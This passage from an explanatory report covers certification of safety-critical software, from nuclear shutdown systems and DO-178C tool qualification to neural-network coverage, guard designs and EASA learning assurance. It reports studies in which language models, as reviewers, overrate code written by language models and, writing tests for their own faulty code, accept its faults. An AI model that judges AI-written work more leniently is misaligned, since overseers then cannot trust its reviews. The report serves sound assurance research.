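The talk is vague about what the teams found. One slide, headed "Misconceptions - Issues", quotes remarks that programmers had added something extra as an improvement, that one coding error affected safety, and that another did not. Kelly does not say which of these remarks were misconceptions.

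The board let Darlington start up, then required Ontario Hydro to rewrite the software under a prescribed process. Kelly concluded that spending more than $30 million had produced "no increase in safety". The check had concentrated on whether the code met its requirements and had neglected the compiler, timing and the purpose of the system. Lawford and Wassyng reply that any mathematical method would have been hard to apply to software written without one in mind. Both points are fair. The board also had doubts about how the company had produced the software, which checking the finished code could not resolve.

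When engineers rewrote the software in the 1990s, they specified the requirements and design in tables from the start. The new program for one of the two shutdown systems had 84 inputs, 27 outputs and about 40,000 lines, including comments. Across both systems, a theorem prover (a program that checks mathematical proofs) verified about 70% of more than 200 design blocks. Engineers justified the rest by hand, including blocks that depended on timing. They also repeated the prover's work by hand, because a fault in the prover could have hidden an error. The regulator checked samples of the work.

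After a change, the tools could rerun all the automated proofs overnight and show which ones no longer held.

### Sizewell B and the British approach

British regulators ask for evidence about both how the software was made and the finished software itself. Their guide on computer-based safety systems, NS-TAST-GD-046, calls the first part "production excellence", meaning the company must show that it specified, designed, built and tested the software to good standards. The second part is "independent confidence-building measures", in which people outside the supplier's team check the finished software and the test programme.

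Sizewell B, a station on the Suffolk coast that began generating in 1995, was an early trial of this approach. Its main protection system runs on computers. Independent teams analysed the finished source code, compared it with the machine code and tested the system in many simulated accidents. A second protection system, built without computers, backs it up.

The two parts catch different problems. A well-run project can still produce a faulty program, and Darlington's program passed its check but came from a process the regulator did not trust. The task force, chaired by a British regulator, also asks for both kinds of evidence, as well as evidence that the staff are competent. It states that its positions still apply when a plant considers using AI.

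### Small programs that rarely change

This kind of checking depends on keeping the software small. Darlington's shutdown programs could be small because a separate computer ran the plant. Much of their work was also simple. Kelly summarises the calculations as testing whether a weighted signal lies between two limits. Engineers could write such rules in tables that plant specialists understood.

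The task force recommends the same division of work. Control systems tend to be more complex than protection systems, so most of its members want companies to claim only modest reliability for control systems and rely on simpler systems for the remaining safety. The restrictions on code also favor simplicity, because a reviewer can follow a program that runs in a fixed order and stores little data from one cycle to the next.

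The software must also stay unchanged long enough to justify the effort. Lawford and Wassyng write that, without mathematical verification, even a fairly minor change to a shutdown system leads to another expensive round of testing and review. Automated proofs reduce that work, but in the Darlington rewrite people still repeated it by hand. At the pace of the original check, the same 60 people would need 50 years to check a million lines.

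## The view that existing rules already cover code written by AI

Regulators approve safety-critical software based on its requirements, traces, reviews and tests. On one view, existing rules therefore already cover AI-written code. If a language model writes a function and the evidence meets every objective for the software level, the function is as acceptable as one written by a person.

The best argument for this view is that the standards never relied on trusting the author. DO-178C's checks exist to catch mistakes such as the missing code for L3 and the mute switch, and they would catch the same kinds of mistakes in a language model's code.

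Several of the view's advocates sell tools for checking code. Qt's *Axivion for AI powered workflows* advertises a code checker that treats AI-generated code "identically" to human-written code. IAR, which sells tools for embedded software, calls compliance with coding rules a "critical gate" as AI writes more C and C++. In Electronic Design's *Agentic AI Workflows* (2026), Gerard Vink of the toolmaker TASKING presents AI agents under human supervision as a way to speed up verification without compromising certification. These companies benefit if the present process stays in place and more code passes through it. But researchers have taken the same position. *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) describes a set of checking tools as "agnostic to the origin of the code" and tests them on modules written by language models.

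### Do the rules require a human?

No objective in DO-178C requires a human author. The standard already covers autocode generators, programs that produce source code from a design model. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a team that uses one must state the generator's options and constraints in its plans and follow them.

The rules are stricter about who may review code. DO-178C defines independent verification as a check by a person other than the item's developer, though it allows a tool to do an equivalent check. It also says that, to keep verification independent, the person who writes tests from the low-level requirements should not be the one who wrote the code from those requirements. In their joint position, the nuclear regulators also expect people to do the independent checking.

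A language model may write the code, but it can replace a reviewer only if the team can show that it reviews as well as a person does. In aviation, the team shows this by qualifying the tool.

### Qualify the tool or check its output

DO-330, a companion to DO-178C, sets out how to qualify a tool. Pothon's *DO-330/ED-215* (2013) explains that the committee wanted to encourage automation, provided that a tool is at least as dependable as the manual process it replaces. A team needs to qualify a tool only if the tool automates, reduces or eliminates some part of the process and nobody verifies its output. *DO-330 Introduction*, by AFuzion, a company that sells training, reduces this to the question "Is the output of the tool otherwise verified?"

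If the answer is no, the team works out which of three criteria applies:

- Criterion 1 covers tools whose output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so that a fault in the tool could insert an error. Autocode generators belong here.
- Criterion 2 covers tools that could fail to detect an error, where the team also uses the result to justify dropping or reducing some other check. An example would be skipping certain tests because a code analyser had found nothing wrong.
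- Criterion 3 covers tools that could fail to detect an error but replace only the check they perform. A program that compares source code with the coding standard, and gets credit for nothing else, belongs here.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the most demanding, to TQL-5:

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
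|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Pothon explains that criterion 2 is stricter than criterion 3 at levels A and B because DO-178C relies on several successive checks to catch errors, and a team that uses a tool under criterion 2 removes one of them. From TQL-4 upwards, the tool's requirements must describe everything the tool does, and someone must verify that the tool complies with them. According to the tool seller Rapita Systems, testing at the highest TQL approaches what level A software needs.

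EASA (2026) applied the same reasoning to AI in a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. According to the paper, AI-based tools whose outputs are "fully and independently verified" may not require qualification. If an organisation relies on a tool's output in a safety-related activity without such verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. EASA was describing its approach, not issuing a rule, and by writing "may not" it kept the option of requiring qualification even when outputs are verified.

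### Writing code, writing tests and reviewing traces

Suppose the landing-gear software is at level A and the team wants to use a language model. DO-178C doesn't mention language models, but its criteria would probably apply like this:

| Use of the model | If nobody checks the output | How to check the output instead |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | criterion 1, TQL-1 | review the code against its requirements, test it and measure coverage |
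| Writing tests | criterion 3, TQL-5 | review each test and its expected result against the requirement |
| Reviewing traces | criterion 3, TQL-5; or criterion 2, TQL-4, if the team drops another check as a result | have a person read both linked items and judge whether they match |

A language model seems unable to meet TQL-1. Its developers would have to write requirements for everything it does and show that it meets them, but its behaviour comes from learned weights, like that of the network that recognises landing gear.

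Language models are also probabilistic. *DO-178C Traceability*, a blog post by leocamello, points out that the same prompt can produce different output on two occasions. A team can largely avoid this by downloading a model, freezing it and turning off the randomness in its word choice. The model is then repeatable but still not predictable. Testers can work through the constructs a compiler accepts one at a time, because its programming language has a fixed grammar, but a language model accepts requirements in English, and a slight rewording may lead it to write a different program.

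Updates cause further trouble. Pothon and Ochem stress that qualification holds only for one project and one use, so a vendor can at most sell a tool as "qualifiable". Even for an ordinary autocode generator, the FAA expects developers to analyse the impact of switching to another generator or another set of options. A company that relies on a vendor's hosted model may have to repeat this analysis every few months. If it freezes the model instead, it may still be using that model years later, after better ones have appeared.

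TQL-5 is more plausible because it doesn't require a full description of the tool. The team would still have to state what the model must achieve and show that it does. An ordinary code checker either implements a rule or doesn't, whereas a language model that reviews traces might catch, say, 95% of the bad ones. Somebody would have to decide whether 95% is good enough, and few companies know what percentage their human reviewers catch.

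For now, the practical choice is to check the model's output, which gives up much of the time saved. A team that uses a model to write code saves the programmer's time but still has to do the reviews, tests and coverage analysis. Using a model to review traces saves almost nothing, because the team can verify a link the model marked as sound only by reviewing it again.

A team could still use the model as an extra reviewer. *FTP 1055*, an informational paper from an aviation user group, says a tool needs no qualification if the team doesn't use it to show compliance with an objective. The model might find faults that people missed, but people would still have as much to read as before. Another option is to qualify a smaller tool that checks the output. Wagner, Cofer and colleagues investigated this approach for NASA, using a program that checks proofs.

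### How AI-written code does against coding rules

Under DO-178C, source code should also follow a coding standard. Many teams use MISRA, a set of rules for C and C++ that began in the car industry and bans constructs that are ambiguous or easy to get wrong. Software can check code against many of these rules, so researchers have used them to grade language models.

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked five chatbots for C++ code to calculate checksums, which reveal whether data has changed in transit. The prompt demanded code "100% compliant" with MISRA. Each chatbot wrote between 52 and 69 lines, and a commercial checker compared them with the 2008 edition of the rules:

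| Chatbot | Violations | Different rules broken |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13 | 4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 18 | 8 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 25 | 9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 9 |
| Meta AI | 67 | 14 |

DeepSeek's code had the fewest violations but did not compile. The totals are also higher than the number of separate mistakes, since 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. When Umer pointed out a violation in the checksum code itself, ChatGPT corrected it. All five systems are now outdated, and one short program from each is weak evidence about current models.

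A larger study compares models with professional programmers. Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, worked with the car-parts maker AUMOVIO. They took 822 functions from its production code, gave language models the requirements and other context for each one, and had the models write the functions afresh. Simple checkers then counted violations of rules inspired by MISRA and by AUTOSAR, another automotive standard. The table gives the average number per function:

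| Author | Coding rules, C | Architecture rules, C | Coding rules, C++ | Architecture rules, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on company code | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| The same, with near-duplicates removed | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's programmers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

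In C, every model's code scored better than the human-written code already in production. Zinovyeva and colleagues warn against concluding that the models' code was better. The models put protective checks everywhere, such as confirming that a pointer (a variable holding a memory address) is not empty before using it. Programmers often omit such a check because another part of the program has already made it. The checkers match patterns in the text of one function, so they count the omission as a violation even if the check was made elsewhere. Unnecessary checks also take up memory and make it harder to work out how long the code will take to run.

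In C++, where the rules depended more on the company's own conventions, its programmers had the fewest coding violations. The three models date from 2024 and 2025 and are now outdated. The team did not compile the functions or test whether they met their requirements.

Nine AUMOVIO developers also tried the assistant on their own work for two weeks. One said that its code always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time.

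Automatic feedback can help models remove many violations from their code. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, had models revise their code using reports from analysis tools. Over 5,000 tasks, the errors one analyser found in code from CodeLlama 7B, a small and long-outdated model, fell from 15,088 to 2,463. These errors were security weaknesses, not breaches of safety rules, but the method should also work for safety rules because MISRA checkers produce similar reports.

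Coding rules therefore look like a manageable problem for AI-written code, but they are a small part of certification. A rule checker would find neither the missing code for L3 nor the mute switch, because it doesn't check code against the requirements.

### When one model writes everything

The main objection applies when one model does several of the jobs. H1 requires the horn to sound when the aircraft's "height is below 500 feet", but doesn't specify height above what. Suppose a language model takes this to mean height above sea level. It writes a low-level requirement to read the height from a barometric altimeter, which can be set to show height above sea level. It then writes code that meets this requirement and tests that supply readings of 400 and 500 feet. The trace table is complete, every test passes and the tests achieve MC/DC. But at an airport 1,000 feet above sea level, the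 reading never drops below 500, so the horn doesn't sound when pilots land with the wheels up.

A reviewer who went back to S1, which specifies height above the ground, could catch the mistake. The same model might repeat it.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured something close to this. They gave five models programming tasks in Python and, from the programs that gave wrong answers, kept the one for each task whose fault was hardest to detect. Each model then wrote tests either in the same conversation in which it had written the faulty program or in a new one where it saw only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

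Tests from the continued conversation detected about 14% of the faults, and tests from the new one detected 25%. Average line coverage was above 95% for every model in both cases, so a coverage report would not have shown the difference.

When a model saw both the task description and the faulty code, its tests did little better than when it saw the code alone. Asking it to reason step by step did not solve the problem either. In one example from *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), a model read a faulty comparison that could never be true, took this to be the intended behaviour and wrote a test that expected it.

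The models were Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, all small or old by the standards of late 2026. Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes and catch more of them. Detection rates were also low partly because the study deliberately used difficult faults. The gap between the two methods is more informative, and it appeared in all five models.

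Code review may be similarly biased. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that language models were more likely to overrate code written by language models than code written by people.

Defenders of the existing rules can answer that the problem is not new, since human teams also share misunderstandings, as the nuclear regulators found with separately written programs. They can add that the standards already contain the remedy. DO-178C calls for tests based on the requirements and, at the higher levels, written by someone other than the programmer. The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues suggests that basing tests on the requirements also works for language models, if the team doesn't show the model the code.

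That answer is good when people write the requirements and the tests and a model writes only the code. If the model misread "height", its code would fail a test written by someone who had read it correctly. The answer is weaker when models write all three. Konstantinou and colleagues found that even tests written in a new conversation missed three quarters of the faults, and they did not try having a different model or a person write the tests.

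Zinovyeva and colleagues list "correlated blind spots" among the risks of their own system and recommend keeping the checker independent of the model that writes the code. They did not measure how much this helps. A model from another company may have been trained on much of the same text and misread the same sentence. Checkers that don't use language models avoid that risk, but they can only compare the code with the requirements they are given.

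DO-178C defines independence in terms of people, so it is unclear whether two conversations with one model, or two models from the same company, would count as one author or two. At level C this hardly matters, because none of the main checks need independence. One programmer may write the code, write the tests and review both. If a language model wrote the code and tests instead, a single engineer could check all its work and comply with DO-178C. EASA's call for "independent" verification of AI output would be a stricter requirement if it became a rule.

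## The view that trained models cannot be traced and should not be relied on alone

A reviewer can read a program written by a language model and ask which requirement each line serves. A reviewer cannot check a trained model this way, because its code, though readable, does not determine what the model does. Some engineers conclude that a trained model cannot meet the rules for the most critical software. They would use one only where its mistakes do little harm or where a simpler system can overrule it.

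### Where the requirements run out

Aravantinos and Diehl argue that engineers turn to neural networks when they have failed to split a problem into smaller ones. If a team could write low-level requirements for recognising a lowered wheel, a programmer could implement them and nobody would need to train a network. The middle columns of the trace table are therefore empty because of the task itself, and a more diligent team could not fill them.

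*Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of finding a runway in a camera image. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look in all weather and lighting conditions, so developers collect millions of images instead, "betting that the data experience will complete the requirement capture".

*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) compares radar and cameras as ways of detecting other aircraft. Engineers can model every step of a radar detection because they understand the physics. A camera image varies with light and weather and contains no direct measure of distance, so engineers have to judge the network that interprets it by its results.

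This part of the argument does not apply to every network. Engineers have trained networks to approximate ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance algorithm. The original algorithm supplies the expected answer for each input, so these networks have a detailed specification, although their weights are no easier to read.

Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain why engineers cannot map a trained model's weights to requirements. A model often has millions of weights, and different weights matter for different inputs, so nobody can follow the effect of a single one. The weights' values come from example data rather than from physics or a requirement. Some models also produce intermediate results that people cannot interpret.

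As Vidot and colleagues point out, the team then cannot use traces to show that it has implemented every requirement or to rule out behaviour that nobody asked for. The mute switch appeared in the trace table as two lines of code without a requirement, but if the camera network had learned to treat every wet wheel as a raised one, no row in the table would show it.

### One photograph can run all the code

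Structural coverage is supposed to help find unintended functions, but it reveals little about a network. A tiny one is enough to show why. Suppose the program reduces each photograph to two numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One is the brightness of the patch where the wheel should appear, and the other is the brightness of the background beside it. The tyre is dark, and the door that covers a raised wheel is pale. The network has two neurons, units that each add up weighted inputs and output the total, or zero if the total is negative:

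```
1  h1 = max(0, w[0]*patch + w[1]*background);
2  h2 = max(0, w[2]*patch + w[3]*background);
3  gear_down = w[4]*h1 + w[5]*h2 > w[6];
```

Training has set the seven weights to −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0.2. With these values, the answer is "down" whenever the patch is more than 0.2 darker than the background.

| Photograph | Patch | Background | h1 | h2 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
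| Gear down | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | down |
| Gear up | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | not down |
| Gear up, oil stain on the door | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | **down** |

The "gear down" photograph runs all three lines, which is full statement coverage. Adding the clean "gear up" photograph makes the comparison in line 3 both true and false across the two tests, and turns each neuron both on and off. Two photographs therefore achieve MC/DC, the strictest coverage measure in aviation, and the network answers both correctly. But it gives the wrong answer when there is an oil stain on the door, so the horn stays silent and the pilots land with the wheels up.

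In ordinary code, different behaviour often depends on different lines or branches, so a line that never ran during testing may indicate untested behaviour. In a trained image model, every photograph runs the same lines. A single photograph would run all the code even if the model's weights were useless.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that a single random input could run all the code of a real neural network. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites this result as evidence that aviation's coverage measures are not representative for neural networks.

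An engineer can work out the rule from a network's weights when there are only seven, even though no single weight contains it. Nobody can do the same calculation in their head for a network with millions of weights.

### Counting neurons instead of lines

Pei and colleagues proposed measuring neuron coverage, the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates above a chosen threshold. High neuron coverage is harder to achieve than high code coverage. Even 10,000 test images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks.

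Other researchers have proposed finer measures. One records the range of each neuron's output during training, divides it into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another counts outputs beyond that range. A measure modelled on MC/DC checks whether a change of sign in one neuron can, by itself, change the sign of another in a neighbouring layer. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, tried six such measures on several networks, including TaxiNet, which helps steer aircraft on the ground.

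High neuron coverage probably does not mean fewer faults. With a threshold of zero, the first two photographs in the table reach 100% coverage but miss the oil stain. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports only a weak link between coverage and robustness, which is how well a network copes with altered inputs. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) cites preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between coverage and either performance or resistance to adversarial attacks, which are inputs altered to cause a mistake. These results are indirect evidence about faults in service, but they give a regulator little reason to accept neuron coverage as a replacement for MC/DC.

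The 2024 paper also explains why better measures may not help. High neuron coverage means the tests exercised many of the features the network learned from its training data. If no training photograph showed a stained door, the network may have learned nothing about stains, and tests without stains could still activate every neuron.

Engineers can work out why tests missed a line of ordinary code, but not why tests missed a neuron, because nobody knows what the neuron is for. They could search for inputs that activate it, as Pei and colleagues did, but DO-178C does not give credit for tests written only to close a coverage gap. Researchers are still arguing over newer versions of neuron coverage, and *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) is a critical review of one of them.

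### Tracing the engineers' decisions

Aravantinos and Diehl accept that the usual traces break down, but want to keep their main benefit, which is that they make people justify what they deliver. They looked for the nearest equivalent of each item in an ordinary software project:

| Ordinary software | Software with a network |
|---|---|
| System and high-level requirements | the same |
| Low-level requirements and architecture | training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
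| Source code | the network's code and its weights |
| Tests against high-level requirements | validation and test data |
| Tests against low-level requirements | none |
| Executable code | the same |

The learning configuration is everything else that affects training, such as random seeds and software versions. The second row follows from the definition of a low-level requirement. The training software needs these three items to produce a network, just as a programmer needs low-level requirements and an architecture to write code. An important difference is that nobody can expect a network to pass all the tests.

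Some of the new links are easy to make, such as the link between a model's weights and the version of the data used to train them. Linking the data to the requirements is harder. If the requirement is to recognise the landing gear in flight, every training photograph traces to it, so the link does not show why any particular photograph was included.

Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model", which divides the conditions of use into parts. For the camera, these might include night, rain, low sun and a half-lowered wheel. Each photograph traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. A part without photographs is a gap in the data. A part with too many photographs is probably too broad, and one with too few is probably too narrow, but Aravantinos and Diehl do not define "too many" or "too few". They allow engineers to write or change the model after collecting the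 data, since traces only have to show that the final items agree. Engineers cannot use the domain coverage model to find a condition that nobody listed, such as a stained door.

They considered linking each weight to the training examples that influenced it most. Software could do this automatically, but a reviewer would learn nothing from the links, because nobody could interpret the role of a single neuron, though interpretability researchers hope to change that. They propose tracing the engineers' decisions instead. Engineers develop a network by trial and error, repeatedly training it, measuring it and changing something. Each version would link to the previous one and to its own score on a single agreed metric, so that a reviewer could check that every change was an improvement. If the team changed the metric, it would have to recheck the whole chain.

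Developers could cheat by submitting only their last version and claiming it was their first attempt. Aravantinos and Diehl consider requiring developers to start from a catalogue of simple networks and extend them in small steps, for example one layer at a time. They admit that this may be too restrictive, because some networks improve only after several additions.

The paper covers only networks trained on a fixed set of labelled data. SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, rejected it in 2019, and Aravantinos and Diehl published the reviews. One reviewer thought it could start a useful discussion, while another found it immature and complained that it neither proposed nor evaluated a concrete metric. The most serious objection came from a reviewer who liked the tracing of versions but wrote that the domain coverage model "does not give any confidence" that a network will meet its high-level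 requirements. This objection seems right, because an assessor of ordinary software can read both linked items and judge whether one satisfies the other. With a network, the assessor can see that a photograph shows rain, but cannot tell from the weights whether the network handles rain correctly.

### A route to level D

Dmitriev and colleagues propose a way to certify a network under the existing rules. The team would train the network while designing the wider system, before software development begins, and then give it to the programmers as low-level requirements. The written requirements for the network would serve as the high-level requirements. A network is a series of simple calculations, so programmers can write code from it with little further information, which meets the definition of low-level requirements. DO-331, the supplement to DO-178C on model-based development, includes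 an example in which a design model plays a similar role.

This is enough at level D because developers have no objectives to meet for low-level requirements or source code. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed the level D objectives and concluded that a network could meet them all, provided it stops learning before it enters service.

The approach fails from level C upwards, where developers must also trace, check and test the low-level requirements. Since the network is the low-level requirements, developers would have to explain which weights serve which purpose. They could use test data to meet most of the objectives for checking the requirements, much as they use simulation for other models, but this would not solve the problems of tracing and coverage.

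The team also cannot avoid the problem by calling the weights a "parameter data item", DO-178C's term for a file of settings, because it would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the file. This is practical for a small configuration table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

The result depends more on how little level D requires than on any special property of networks. If a missing landing-gear warning counts as major, the camera network needs level C and cannot use this approach.

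Dmitriev and colleagues planned to extend their analysis to higher levels. A year later, Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked for the autonomous-flight company Xwing, used a different method. They treat the model as a black box and estimate how often it fails across its operational design domain, the stated conditions under which it is meant to work. In their illustrative figures, failing to detect a runway is a major failure, acceptable once in 10,000 approaches, while a wrong pitch angle could be catastrophic and is acceptable only once in a billion.

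The formula for testing reactor protection systems would require about 46,000 representative approaches without a failure to give 99% confidence that the runway target is met, and about 4.6 billion for the pitch target. Durand and colleagues reduce the number by choosing simulated tests efficiently, but their estimate then depends on the simulator and on a complete list of operating conditions. ED-324, a standard for machine learning in aviation, also limits how critical a trained model's function may be.

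### How a guard works

The alternative is to let a simpler system override the model. Durand and colleagues also do this. Their runway detector does not operate the aircraft's controls, and conventionally certified subsystems monitor its output and keep it within bounds.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that engineers need a near-complete understanding of how a critical component behaves, and that this is infeasible for AI. They therefore recommend trusting the AI parts as little as possible and guarding them with less complex systems, some of which engineers can build and certify conventionally. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) call this the "safe use of AI" and prefer it to pursuing "safe AI". They expect training to leave language models with "huge numbers of individually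 rare defects", so they want checks outside the model.

A guard runs alongside the model and steps in when something crosses a limit. If a drone must stay within a boundary, for example, the guard needs the drone's position, the boundary, and a safe way to end the flight. It does not need the autopilot's reasons for choosing a route, so engineers can keep the guard's code short and trace every line, even if the autopilot contains a neural network.

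The landing-gear team could build a guard by keeping the old sensor, a switch on the gear, alongside the camera:

```
warning = airborne && height_ft < 500
          && !(camera_down && switch_down);
```

In flight below 500 feet, the horn now stays silent only if both sensors report that the gear is down. If an oil stain causes the camera network to report wrongly that the gear is down, the switch still reports that it is up, and the horn sounds. The team can base its safety claim on the switch and treat the camera as extra protection in case the switch sticks. This design causes more false alarms, because an error in either sensor can set off the horn.

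This guard is simple because a switch can measure the same fact as the camera. If the camera had to spot a damaged tyre instead, no switch could detect the damage, so the guard would have to recognise it in the picture, which is the task that required a network. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that perception is difficult to provide without AI and that the guard may have to use it too. They want a guard that uses AI to differ in design from the model and to be demonstrably more reliable. That is demanding, because two networks trained on similar photographs may fail on the same images, just as separately written programs can share faults.

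Bloomfield and Rushby note that when an answer is easier to check than to find, traditional software can check it. If a network proposes a flight path, for example, an ordinary program could compare it with a map of the terrain. This program, or guard, also needs a safe response when it rejects the network's output. A reactor can be shut down, but a guard that rejects guidance seconds before touchdown needs another way to land the aircraft or abandon the landing.

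Durand and colleagues argue that allowing only models that people can interpret would limit performance and prevent safety improvements. A guard is less restrictive because it keeps the output within limits while still allowing an opaque model to be used.

### Where nuclear regulators stand

Nuclear plants already separate complex control systems from simple protection systems, which makes it easier to introduce AI outside the protection system. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain have encouraged work on AI, but their main statements do not settle whether a trained model may perform a safety function such as shutting down a reactor.

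In an October 2024 report, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides and found the framework "generally sufficient" for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. Nuclear Engineering International reports a similar finding that the guides on software for safety-related uses were adequate but might need a supplement.

This conclusion is modest, because a rule can permit a technology without explaining how an applicant could comply. In Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis, speaking for the agency, called the regulations flexible enough but said of verifying explainability that "it gets a little more nuanced." According to slides on the NRC's website, without guidance, both the applicant and the evaluator find it difficult to assess whether an application is complete. The NRC says it published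 an AI strategic plan in September 2025 and was still discussing regulatory and technical questions at a public workshop a year later.

Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, and Britain's, the ONR, joined the NRC in publishing *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a set of high-level principles. The topics include how to manage a system according to the consequences of its failure and its level of autonomy, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK regulators issue nuclear AI guidelines*. The ONR then set up a regulatory sandbox, a trial to explore uses of AI with industry. Hall reports in *Exploring AI in nuclear regulation* that the sandbox had government funding and was due to run until March 2026.

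The nuclear regulators' task force holds that its 2026 joint position still applies to AI. That position requires category A code to be traceable and easy to read, which would be difficult to achieve with a trained model.

Less critical uses of AI are closer to adoption. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) describes an exercise in which experts from across the nuclear field worked through a mock case for AI that monitors a plant in real time.

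## The view that a trained model should be traced to its data instead

Nobody can trace a trained model's weights to requirements, so some engineers conclude that such a model should never perform a critical function alone. EASA and a joint committee of EUROCAE and the American standards body SAE International argue instead that the data, the training process and the test results must provide the justification that code once provided, because data determines how the model behaves.

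EASA took this position early, and Aviation Today's *EASA Awaits Industry Feedback* (2021) quotes its proposal to shift assurance towards "the correctness and completeness/representativeness of the data" and towards the learning itself. In September 2026 EASA told other aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". SAE International and EUROCAE's slides *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) give the committee's reasons for this view, one of which is that a machine, not a person, produces a trained model's low-level design.

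EASA calls its replacement learning assurance. Under the definition quoted in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, it consists of planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, generalise (perform about as well on new inputs as on familiar ones), and be robust to noisy or unusual inputs.

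### Tracing a runway detector

EASA worked out the method in two projects with the company Daedalean. By May 2021 the two had investigated every step, according to AVweb's *Daedalean and EASA Conclude Second Project*. EASA's 2024 guidance includes a visual landing guidance system from this work as a use case.

Suppose a company wants to build something similar: a camera in the aircraft's nose and a network that marks the runway on the pilots' display. (The details here are invented.) The company would keep these traces:

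| Step | Trace | What a gap would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Define the operational design domain | each operating condition to a system requirement | a condition that crews will meet but nobody planned for, such as snow |
| Write data requirements | each data requirement to an operating condition | a condition for which nobody plans to collect photographs |
| Collect and label photographs | each photograph to a data requirement, a flight, a camera and the person who marked the runway | a requirement with no photographs, or labels that nobody can vouch for |
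| Separate training and test sets | each photograph to one set only | photographs that serve for both training and testing |
| Train the network | each version of the network to its data, software and settings | a network that the company cannot reproduce |
| Verify the trained network | each requirement and operating condition to test results | a requirement or condition that nobody tested |
| Convert the network for the aircraft's computer | the deployed file to the trained network | software that differs from what the company tested |
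| Verify the deployed version | its test results to those of the trained network | errors that the conversion introduced |

Engineers often draw ordinary development as a V, with requirements and design going down one side and testing coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for data and training and calls the result a "W-shaped" process.

The later steps all depend on the operational design domain. EASA calls it a "proxy" for traceability, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the agency's latest guidance. Engineers cannot trace a network's answer to a rule, but they can check that the network produced it under conditions the company had declared.

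Covering every combination of these conditions soon requires a very large number of photographs. Four kinds of light, three kinds of weather and two runway surfaces make 24 combinations, so a company that wants 2,000 photographs of each must collect 48,000. If it also wants five ranges of distance, it needs 240,000. EASA does not specify the tools or processes for this work. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes a process that derives the network's operating conditions step by step from a description of how people will use the whole system.

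Separating the training and test sets is easy to get wrong. A camera takes many nearly identical photographs during one approach. If some go into the training set and others into the test set, the network can score well by memorizing that airport. The company should therefore put all photographs of an airport in the same set.

When verifying the trained network, the company has to check the results for each condition as well as the total. Suppose the network marks the runway correctly in 9,900 of 10,000 test photographs, or 99%. If 200 of the photographs show a low sun and the network gets 60 of those wrong, its accuracy in low sun is only 70%.

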